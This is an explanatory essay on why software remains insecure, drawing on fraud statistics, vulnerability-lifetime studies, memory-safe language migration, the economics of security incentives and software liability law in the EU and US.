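Banks also started to ask for one-time passcodes, and criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing them. The passcodes still did some good, as the average loss in a fraudulent remote purchase fell from £300 to £132. Criminals now have to defraud more than twice as many cards to steal the same amount.

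Other criminals bypass the card and persuade the victim to send the money. Losses from these scams grew from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025. In 2020, more than half of the losses came from scams that divert a payment meant for somebody real, such as a solicitor. Banks can catch some of these by checking that the payee's name matches the account, and their share of losses has dropped to just under a quarter. Over the same period, losses rose by more than these fell in scams where the victim intends to pay the person who turns out to be the criminal, for a fake investment or in a fake romance. UK Finance wants technology companies to bear more of the cost of fraud that starts on their platforms, so it has an interest in what its commentary says, but the loss figures clearly show the shift.

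The chips may not have caused all of this. People were already moving their shopping online, and online fraud would have grown with it. The card networks also changed who pays for fraud when they brought in chips, and the change in liability alone could make banks more or less careful. The United States is a useful check because it switched late, in 2015. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that remote fraud on US debit cards did not surge after the switch the way it had in many other countries. On the larger card networks, it rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose no faster in the two-year periods that followed.

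Her explanations fit the idea of adaptation fairly well, though. American criminals had less reason to move to remote fraud, because they could still use copied magnetic stripes and shops often didn't ask for a PIN. American companies had also built better defences against online fraud by then. But remote fraud kept rising, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that it was still rising in 2023.

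So criminals do switch methods, but they don't recover everything they lose. British card fraud as a share of spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. King reports that 98% of French cardholders had strong authentication for online purchases by 2017. Both online fraud and total card fraud fell in France that year. Criminals had presumably started with the method that paid best, so each switch left them with one that was harder or less profitable.

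### Why attackers ignore most weak targets

Attackers use very few of the published flaws, whereas they would use every flaw they knew about if they adapted without limit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those six months. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* gives a higher share, about 6%, because it counts every published flaw that anyone has ever seen attackers use. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 7%.

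These figures all leave out undetected attacks, and spies try to avoid detection. A small share of flaws can also do a lot of damage, since an intruder needs only one, and 495 exploited flaws in half a year is nearly three a day. The trend is more informative than the level. The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. About 200 flaws were first exploited in the 31 days after publication, almost the same number as Garrity found in 2024 and 2025. He warns that attackers may still exploit the rest of the published flaws, but so far it looks as if they already had more flaws than they could use.

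Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, had offered an explanation for this years earlier in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They began by observing that most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, nearly all of these people should have been victims.

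They answer that an attacker who goes after strangers for money has to make a profit across everyone he attacks. That can be hard even when many people have terrible passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100 uses their dog's name as a bank password, and that finding out the name of a stranger's dog takes £1 worth of work. A criminal who tries this on a million people spends £1 million and gets into 10,000 accounts. If the bank stops nine thefts out of ten and the rest bring in £500 each, he earns £500,000 and loses half of what he spent.

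It would pay if the attacker knew whom to attack. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, a mammogram comes back positive about 14 times as often for women who have breast cancer as for women who don't, and researchers have had decades and millions of cases to improve it.

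The attacker then has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "mules", people who accept a stolen transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. According to Herley, the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

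Parts of this argument are dated. Herley mentioned ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, only as one possible strategy. It has since become a major criminal business, and it avoids the resale problem because the victim is the buyer. Work on individual victims may be getting cheaper too. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, two companies that sell fraud detection write that criminals use AI to personalise and automate their attacks. If finding out about the dog cost a penny, the invented scheme above would make a profit of £490,000.

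Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers who want one particular victim, whether for revenge or for a government. Paddy is such an attacker. He doesn't need to make a profit, and he won't switch from the army's computer to one that is easier to break into. Anderson's model is therefore the better guide for an army or a power company. For most other people, a defence that merely makes attacks unprofitable may be good enough, at least until the attackers' costs change.

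### Do attackers create insecurity or reveal it?

Attackers mostly reveal insecurity that is already there. The server lacked a length check before anyone sent it 200 bytes, and Paddy's bug was in Windows before he found it. Adaptation explains why defences that leave the flaw in place tend to become less effective over time, and why some of the harm moves elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why there were so many flaws to find.

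The best case for saying that attackers create insecurity is that they sometimes invent a new kind of attack. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a way to read data that a program should not be able to see. It works because modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and a wrong guess leaves traces. Most makers had built fast processors that way since the 1990s, and the chips did what their designers intended. Spectre turned a design that engineers had regarded as sound into a vulnerability, though the traces had been there for twenty years. The researchers changed what designers had to guard against. This is the specification problem again, with someone actively looking for what the specification left out.

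Removing attackers instead of flaws has been slow. British banks have paid for their own police unit since 2004, and UK Finance says the unit has made 2,445 arrests and broken up or disrupted 421 organised crime groups. Fraud cases still reached a record of nearly 4.1 million in 2025. Criminals found many other ways to steal, but counterfeit card losses had fallen by 87% in nine years because they never found a cheap way to copy the chip.

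## Is old code to blame?

British banks left the magnetic stripe on their chip cards so that the cards would still work in machines that couldn't read chips. Software is full of leftovers like this, which programmers call "legacy". On one view, most of today's vulnerabilities come from legacy code. If so, new software should have far fewer flaws than old software, and the total number of flaws should fall as the old code disappears.

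### Four things called legacy

People use "legacy" to describe old code, languages, interfaces and devices. Suppose a company has sold a hospital scanner since 2005. The code that reads its image files dates from the first model and copies each image into memory without checking the length. The programmers who wrote it have left, and their successors are afraid to change it. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that developers who fear breaking an old system use strange workarounds, which add new flaws and leave the old ones in place.

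This year the company added a feature that sends images to doctors' phones. The programmers wrote the new code in C, an old language, because the rest of the software is in C, and they forgot the length check again.

The scanner also has to send images to the hospital's archive, which dates from 2008 and can't handle passwords. The programmers know how to build a safer connection, but they keep the weak one because a scanner that required a password couldn't deliver its images.

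Finally, suppose the company adds the missing length checks and publishes a patch. One scanner in the basement keeps running the 2016 version, because nobody updates it or the company no longer patches that model. It has the same flaws as when it arrived, but more people know about them every year.

These problems need different remedies. Rewriting the image reader doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistake in new C code, and the scanner in the basement stays insecure even if new features are written in a safer language.

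### How long flaws stay in the code

Old code may not get safer with age. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they do, the software would have so many flaws that fixing the ones found made no visible difference.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether old code was to blame for the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62%) had been there since the first version they studied. Code unchanged since that version still made up 61% of the system, so old code had about its proportional share of the flaws.

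A fairer comparison counts vulnerabilities over the same length of time after each release. Within four years of release, people had reported 5.8 vulnerabilities per million lines in the original code, and the figures work out at 6.2 for code added in the next seven versions. The comparison is rough, because the team had already audited the original code and because renamed files inflated the count of new lines. But it gives no sign that programmers had learned to write safer C.

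The original code did improve with age. Reports of flaws in it fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser. They found that both programs had become more secure over time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

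Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in a wider range of programs. They studied 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. The date of the fix is usually on record, but the date of introduction is hard to find, so they estimated it by averaging the dates when programmers had last changed the lines around each fix. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for individual vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

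The flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, or about four years. The average ranged from two years in Chromium to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The average age of the flaws that programmers fixed rose by about 43 days each year.

One hopeful explanation for the rise is that people are finding old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. In 2010 a kernel developer told the journalist Jonathan Corbet that this was happening in Linux, where new tools were turning up holes that were mostly ancient. Commenters on LWN made much the same argument in 2026, saying that the flood of reports was clearing a backlog. If this had been true in the meantime, young flaws should have become scarcer among those that programmers fixed. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the distribution of the flaws' ages kept the same general shape and stretched as the code aged. They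 thought it more likely that programmers were adding flaws at least about as fast as they removed them.

More encouragingly, vulnerable code in the same data was younger on average than the rest, and in Chromium the gap widened over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues think parts of the code may mature until they have few flaws left. It's also possible that nobody looks at those parts.

New software may look safer than it is, because attackers don't know it yet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular products. In 62% of the releases, the first exploitable flaw took longer to find than the second did after it. The median time to the first was 110 days. Ordinary bug reports, by contrast, come fastest just after a release.

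Of the first flaws to appear, 77% also affected earlier versions of the product. In Windows Vista, 61% of vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows. Clark and colleagues argue that attackers find flaws faster in code they have had years to study, so reusing old code helps them. These figures are probably the strongest evidence against old code. But if most of each release is old code, most of its flaws will be old even if the old lines are no worse than the new ones. Nobody outside Microsoft could count the old lines in Vista, so the 61% figure doesn't show whether they were worse.

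A newer analysis of Linux seems to show much faster progress. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 kernel bugs of every kind, only 158 of which had CVE numbers. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. A programmer introduced one in August 2006 by forgetting a check while fixing a different bug, and nobody corrected it until August 2025. To trigger it, a developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

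Qu also reports that programmers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 0% of those from 2010. The 0% can't be right, because her method relies on a tag that kernel developers adopted only around 2013. Programmers use the tag in a fix to name the change it repairs, so quick fixes to bugs from 2010 are missing from the data. The rise from 54% for bugs introduced in 2018 to 69% for those from 2022 is more believable. Her bugs also have shorter lives than the Linux vulnerabilities in the 2022 study, which lasted 4.7 years on average. That makes sense, because programmers catch many ordinary bugs before a release, and bugs caught that early rarely get CVE numbers.

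### What happens when only the new code is safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay. If λ is the average lifetime, the chance that a flaw is still in the code after time t is about exp(−t/λ). The half-life, when this chance falls to one half, is λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ. With an average of 1,501 days, the half-life is about 1,040 days, a little under three years.

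In 2024 Google used this pattern to argue that a company can make a large C or C++ program much safer without rewriting it. If flaws decay exponentially with an average lifetime of λ years, new code has exp(5/λ) times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, provided both started with the same number per line. The ratio is 3.4 with the average lifetime in the 2022 study, and 7.4 with the lifetime of about 2.5 years that Google had seen in its own projects. So work on preventing flaws is most effective in new code.

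For example, suppose a company's programmers add 100 memory flaws a year and the average flaw lasts 2.5 years. The program will settle at 250 flaws, with 100 added and 100 fixed each year. If the company then writes all new code in Rust and leaves the old C alone apart from ordinary bug fixes, 250 × exp(−t/2.5) flaws will remain after t years. If it instead pays for a huge rewrite that removes half the flaws at once, but keeps writing new code in C, it will have 250 − 125 × exp(−t/2.5) flaws after t years.

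| Years from now | Flaws if all new code is in Rust | Flaws after a rewrite, with new code still in C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 125 |
| 1 | 168 | 166 |
| 2 | 112 | 194 |
| 5 | 34 | 233 |
| 10 | 5 | 248 |

The rewrite has lost its advantage after a year, and after ten years the company is almost back where it started.

No company could change its programming language overnight, and Google assumed in its simulation that the change took ten years. The number of memory flaws in the simulation fell even though the program, including its unsafe code, kept growing during that time.

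Android has followed this course fairly closely. Its developers began to move new code to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The share was 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. Google says the number of memory flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. An increase in other kinds of flaw could account for the drop to 24% by itself only if their number had grown tenfold.

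The decline may have causes besides the change in languages. Google was also making its old C and C++ code safer during these years, and suggests this as a reason Android did better than the simulation. But the number of flaws fell even though the old code was still there, so most of Android's memory flaws must have come from new code written in C and C++. In the scanner example, the feature for doctors' phones was doing more harm than the 2005 image reader.

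Google overstates the case when it cites the 2022 study as confirmation that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. The median flaw in that study was almost three years old when programmers fixed it. All these lifetime figures also exclude undiscovered flaws, which may last much longer.

The decay can also be slower. Exponential models didn't fit the OpenBSD data. In the model that did fit, the rate of new reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024 a day over 7.5 years. An exponential decline of that size would mean an average lifetime of about ten years. If flaws lasted that long at the company in the example, 61% of them would remain five years after the switch to Rust, instead of 14%. People may have searched OpenBSD harder in the later years, which would hide some of the improvement, but Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure that.

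### Translating the old code by machine

If old flaws disappear slowly, converting the old code to Rust would also be useful, but doing it by hand is expensive. Google has converted a few exposed parts of Chromium, where Rust code now reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR, for "Translating All C to Rust", to automate the work. DARPA wants tools that produce the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write.

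Translating C into safe Rust is hard because C code can leave out information that Rust needs. Suppose a C function receives the address of a buffer and a number. The number may be the buffer's size, the length of the message, or something unrelated, and C doesn't require the programmer to specify which. A Rust programmer would pass the buffer and its size together so that Rust could check every access. To do the same, a translator has to work out where the size comes from, perhaps by reading code in a dozen other files. Older tools such as C2Rust avoid the problem by copying the C almost line for line into "unsafe" Rust. The result compiles and behaves like the original, so if the original could write past the end of the buffer, the translation can too.

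Language models can guess what the original programmer meant, but programmers then have to check the guess. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, described using AI tools to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code, whose output had to match the C++ version's exactly. He directed the work in many small steps, and the engine already had tens of thousands of tests. Much old code has few tests, and sometimes nobody knows which of its oddities other programs depend on.

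In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced a more ambitious goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. He soon had to explain that this was a research project and that Microsoft wasn't rewriting Windows. TRACTOR is also a research project, and it tests its tools on sample programs. These efforts have shown that machines can speed up the translation of well-tested code, but Android's memory flaws fell because people wrote new code in safe languages, while the old code stayed in place.

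Even a perfect translation of the scanner's code would leave some of its security problems unfixed. A password check missing from the old code would also be missing from the new code, and the hospital's archive would still need the weak interface.

### Machines that nobody updates

The case against old devices is much stronger than the case against old code. On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled the first version of SMB, a file-sharing protocol from the 1980s. Microsoft had introduced a successor about ten years earlier but kept supporting the old version so that older machines could still connect. Microsoft had also published a patch for the flaw 59 days before the attack.

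WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 health service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Many people had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. The programming mistake and the interface were both old, but the Windows 7 computers were vulnerable only because their owners had not installed the patch.

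Old versions also get patches late, even when developers still maintain them. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,464 vulnerabilities through six versions of Linux that developers maintain side by side for long-term users. The developers fixed the newer versions sooner, and the older ones kept more unresolved flaws. A flaw's official severity score made almost no difference to how quickly they fixed it. Kernel developers give a CVE number to nearly any fix that might affect security, so many of these flaws are minor. But an owner who stays on an old version for stability can wait longer for the serious fixes too.

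Some owners don't know what they have to update. In 2021, Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, was found to have a flaw that let strangers run their own code. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often inside a component of another component. Security teams spent months looking for copies, and Communications of the ACM later reported that they still hadn't found them all.

Other owners know what they have but can't get a patch. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when about 40% of Windows computers still ran it, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Owners could sign up for further patches for a limited time, and many could move to Windows 11. But a supermarket with the refrigeration controller that Copeland stopped patching in March 2026 can only disconnect it from the network or replace it.

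## Do software makers have enough reason to build securely?

If an intruder uses one of those controllers to switch off the freezers, the supermarket loses the food, but Copeland has already been paid. The economic explanation starts from this difference between who could prevent a failure and who suffers from it. It also has to account for why customers don't buy something safer.

### Shipping on Tuesday

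Many kinds of software become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. An operating system is more useful if many programs run on it, and programmers write for the system with the most users. Anderson's 2001 paper describes two other features of the software business. The first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, which favours the company with the most customers. Customers also find it expensive to switch once they have files, training and add-ons that work with only one product. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, and an early lead can decide which one.

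Suppose two companies are building rival systems for a new kind of tablet. One ships in January without a security review. The other spends six months on a review and ships in July, when the first already has two million users and 5,000 apps. A buyer in July must choose between a tablet with 5,000 apps and a safer one with 50. The second company may never catch up, and its investors could fairly blame the review. Anderson thinks "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational in many such markets.

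Platform companies also face pressure from outside programmers, whose apps they need. It is easier to write apps for a system that lets every app read every file than for one that requires each app to get permission. Anderson explains the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 this way. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, so the controls often made no difference. According to Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics*, once a company dominates its market, it adds security, sometimes more than its customers need, and designs that security to make leaving harder for them.

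### A hundred good cars

Customers might still pay extra for a safer product if they could recognise one. Anderson used an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't.

A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer the average value, $2,000. A good car is worth $3,000, so its owner keeps it. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are left on sale, the price drops to $1,000. No good car is sold, even if somebody in town would gladly pay $3,000 for a car they knew to be good. Even with 180 good cars and only 20 bad ones, the average is $2,800, which is still less than a good car is worth. In real life, some owners have to sell and accept the discount, so some good cars stay on the market.

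In Anderson and Moore's software version of the used-car example, one antivirus program costs $10 and a better one costs $20. Buyers who can't tell them apart buy the cheap one, and the maker of the better one can't recover what it spent. Software can be worse than used cars in one respect, because the maker often doesn't know how secure its product is either, so even an honest company has little to tell its customers.

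Independent inspection should help, but less so when makers choose their inspectors. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products it planned to use itself. Under the later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, the maker pays the evaluator and can look for the least demanding laboratory. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in every one. Moore and Anderson (2011) complained of repeated gaming of such schemes. Large customers can hire their own testers, though, so this part of the theory applies best to small buyers and new products.

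### Somebody else's computer

Even if better labels let buyers judge security perfectly, buyers would still not pay for the part that protects strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon.

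Insecure computers can do a lot of harm to people other than their owners. In 2010 a network of hijacked computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, concluded that every dollar the operators made cost everyone else about $100. The owners of the hijacked computers may have noticed nothing worse than a slow machine.

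### Phantom withdrawals

The best-known evidence for the economic explanation comes from cash machines. In the 1980s and early 1990s, bank customers in several countries complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they insisted they had not made. An American court sided with one of them, Dorothy Judd, against Citibank, holding that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could prove otherwise. Federal rules then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks instead told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card.

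According to Anderson's 2001 paper, American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. He attributes this to moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes how this worked. Bank staff who stole a customer's card and PIN usually used them at nearby machines. The banks reasoned that a computer fault would scatter bad transactions across the country, so a disputed withdrawal close to home had to be the customer's fault. They kept no central record of complaints that might have revealed a pattern, and dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught.

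British banks didn't seem to know how often their cash machines went wrong. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. Within months, under pressure from a lawsuit, the figure had risen to one in 34,000, about 44 times as many. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* also describes a police constable who came back from holiday to an empty account and complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. It emerged at the trial that the bank had investigated none of its 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The constable was convicted but later won his appeal.

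The comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than its fame suggests. The claim about spending rests on one kind of equipment, the hardware security module, which is roughly a PC in a safe that handles PINs so that the bank's programmers never see them. British banks used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought one. But a security budget covers much more than these modules, and banks in New York and Los Angeles also paid for cameras. Neither of Anderson's early papers gives total fraud losses for the two countries. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* even credits the American rules with promoting cryptography, which is hard to reconcile with banks choosing not to buy the hardware for it.

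The law also differed less than the usual story suggests. About 2,000 British customers sued 13 banks for £2 million, according to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). In May 1993 the banks formally admitted in that case that they had the burden of proof, according to *ATMs*, a web page by the customers' barrister. In practice they thought it enough to state that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at the time.

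Anderson explained the spending gap between American and British banks only after the fact. He recalls that it still puzzled him in 2000, when Varian suggested moral hazard. Liability was also not the only difference between the two countries, since the United States had thousands of banks, many of them small, while a few large ones dominated Britain.

The case is better evidence of how liability works than of how much it matters. A bank that has to refund a customer has a reason to find out what happened. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers had predicted a very large number of them if they refunded customers. But these banks ran their own systems, and companies that sell software to strangers may behave differently.

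### What a published flaw costs

If software makers lose little when a flaw becomes public, their share prices should hardly move. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested this in a 2007 paper on 147 vulnerability announcements from 1999 to 2004. They compared the change in each company's share price on the day of the announcement with the change they would have expected given the market's movement. If a share would normally have risen by 1% but rose by only 0.4%, they attributed the difference of 0.6 percentage points to the announcement.

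The average loss was about 0.6%. It was larger for small companies, companies in competitive markets, severe flaws and flaws with no patch ready. An earlier version of the paper put the average loss at $860 million per announcement. So investors do punish flaws, and they do so most where customers can easily leave, as the theory predicts. But a share price can move 0.6% on an ordinary day, and the sample came from newspapers and industry alerts, which favour alarming flaws. It's also hard to believe that the full $860 million loss lasted, because almost any security programme would then have paid for itself by preventing one announcement.

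The company that gets broken into is usually a customer of the software maker, and often it doesn't lose much either. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises a study by its researcher Sasha Romanosky, which found that the typical breach cost a company about $200,000, roughly its yearly security budget, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. If a company expects one such breach every ten years, its expected loss is $20,000 a year, so doubling a $200,000 security budget would cost ten times as much as it could save. Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* also concludes that underspending on security often makes business sense.

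Carrier Management (2016) contrasts this figure with $3.5 million per breach from the Ponemon Institute, which surveyed 314 companies. Romanosky used a commercial database of 12,000 incidents. Much of the gap arises because "typical" can mean either the median or the average. In his data, the median data breach cost $170,000, but a few enormous breaches raised the average to nearly $6 million. A cautious company should pay attention to the average. But both measures count only what the breached company lost. If thieves use its records to open credit accounts in its customers' names, neither measure includes most of that damage.

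Ashish Arora, Telang and two co-authors studied how makers behave once a flaw is known, using a public database and records from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a maker had a 10% chance of finishing a patch in a given week while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 25% and cut the typical wait from about six and a half weeks to about two and a half.

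These software makers could evidently have patched faster, so part of the delay was a choice. Money can't be the whole explanation, because open-source projects patched faster than commercial companies. Disclosure also has a drawback. Anderson and Moore summarise related work by Arora and others in which attacks rose at first, though the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time.

### Two things Microsoft wanted to protect

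In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software. The consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took training and reviewed code. The company put the cost at about $100 million, or 0.35% of that year's revenue. It later made security reviews a permanent part of development.

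By Microsoft's own count, Windows XP, released in 2001, had 119 published vulnerabilities in its first year, and Windows Vista, released in 2007, had 66. Vulnerabilities in its database software fell more sharply, from 34 in the first three years of SQL Server 2000 to 3 in the same period for SQL Server 2005. More people were looking for flaws by then, so the raw counts may understate the improvement. But few people used Vista in its first year, and attackers tend to take longer to find flaws in unfamiliar code, which could make the improvement look larger than it was. The reviewers also missed the file-sharing flaw that WannaCry exploited in 2017, which was in old code that went into Vista and Windows 7.

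Even so, the timing fits the economic explanation well. Microsoft acted after it had won its market, when its largest customers were talking about leaving. Its security programme cost a small fraction of revenue and was followed by far fewer flaws. No government forced Microsoft to act, which counts against Schneier's claim that industries become safer only when forced.

The Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in November 2013, had even better protection. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they lose money when a console runs pirated copies. Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker. A small program built into the processor checks Microsoft's digital signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on.

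The design held for more than ten years. In 2024 a hacker known as carrot_c4k3 published an exploit that took over the part of the console that runs apps, but not the part that runs games, and Microsoft patched it. In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a full break of the original model. He briefly lowered the processor's voltage at two precise moments during start-up. The first drop made the processor skip a step that protects memory, and the second diverted it into code he had supplied. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because the program he attacked is part of the chip, but an attacker has to open and rewire each console.

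Twelve years is remarkable for a device that anybody could buy and take apart, but incentive wasn't the only reason. The rule "run only what Microsoft has signed" is much easier to specify than most security requirements, and Microsoft controlled both the hardware and the software. Attackers also had less reason to try, because hobbyists could run their own programs by switching on a developer mode, and pirates could get most of the games on a PC.

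Nintendo also wanted to stop piracy on the Switch, which went on sale in March 2017. In April 2018 researchers published a way to take control of the console as it started up. The start-up program in its Nvidia chip lacked a length check, as did the server with the 64-byte buffer. Microsoft had wanted to stop piracy on its first Xbox too, but hackers broke it within months of its release. By 2013 Microsoft had learned from two generations of broken consoles, so both motive and experience shaped the console it released that year.

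### Perhaps insecurity is worth it

Some people accept that makers spend little on security but don't think anything has gone wrong. In *Why Software Remains Insecure*, Miessler (2018) argues that insecure software persists because the benefits to society of making programs quickly and cheaply have far outweighed the harm. He expected security to improve when the harm began to rival the benefits, which he thought would take long internet outages, bankrupt companies and large numbers of deaths.

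He is surely right that some insecurity is worth accepting. Formally proving a recipe app correct, as was done for the seL4 kernel, would waste money. Romanosky's figures also fit this view, since a typical breach gives a company no strong reason to change.

To show that today's level of security is efficient, Miessler would have to show that further improvements would cost more than they save, including what they save for people other than the software's maker. Comparing total benefits with total harm doesn't show this. Suppose a program is worth £100 million a year to its users, and its flaws cause £10 million of harm, a tenth of which falls on the maker. A better way of writing the program would cost £3 million and prevent £8 million of the harm. The maker would save only £800,000, so it refuses. The program's benefits are still ten times its harm and everyone goes on tolerating it, but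 society is £5 million a year worse off than it could be.

Nobody has good enough figures on the harm insecure software does to strangers to settle this question in general, but the answer is fairly clear for some flaws. Google's developers were no slower in Rust than in C++, and their Rust code had far fewer memory errors. A company that starts a new program in C++ today, with no old code to fit in with, is therefore probably making a poor trade-off for society. But Miessler may well be right about access rules that somebody has to work out case by case.

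### Laws that send the bill to the maker

As of December 2026, the European Union has gone furthest in holding software companies responsible for insecure products. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software, whether sold on its own or inside devices such as phones and routers, but not free software that nobody supplies commercially. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send fuller details within 72 hours.

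From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, makers may not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must ship products with secure settings and provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But makers will assess their own compliance for most products, so the effect of the rules depends a good deal on whether national authorities check.

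The EU's new Product Liability Directive works through the courts. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect, and the maker is still liable if a criminal exploited the flaw. If the technical evidence is too complicated for the injured person, a court may presume part of what they would otherwise have to prove.

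Only people can claim under the directive, so a company whose factory stops gets nothing. They can claim only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. You may have a claim if intruders wipe your family photographs, but the directive probably won't help if they copy the photographs and post them online, unless the distress makes you ill. Data protection law might help in that case.

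The United States has no general law that makes software companies liable for insecure products. Their licences disclaim most responsibility, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses that a contract could have covered. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made its program read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's claim of gross negligence go ahead, and a contractual cap may not apply to such a claim.

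The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to shift liability to software makers, but Congress didn't pass a law. The government also required its suppliers to attest that they develop software securely. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement and left the decision to each agency. The government can still sue suppliers that misrepresent what they sell. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle a claim that it had sold federal agencies machines with known software weaknesses.

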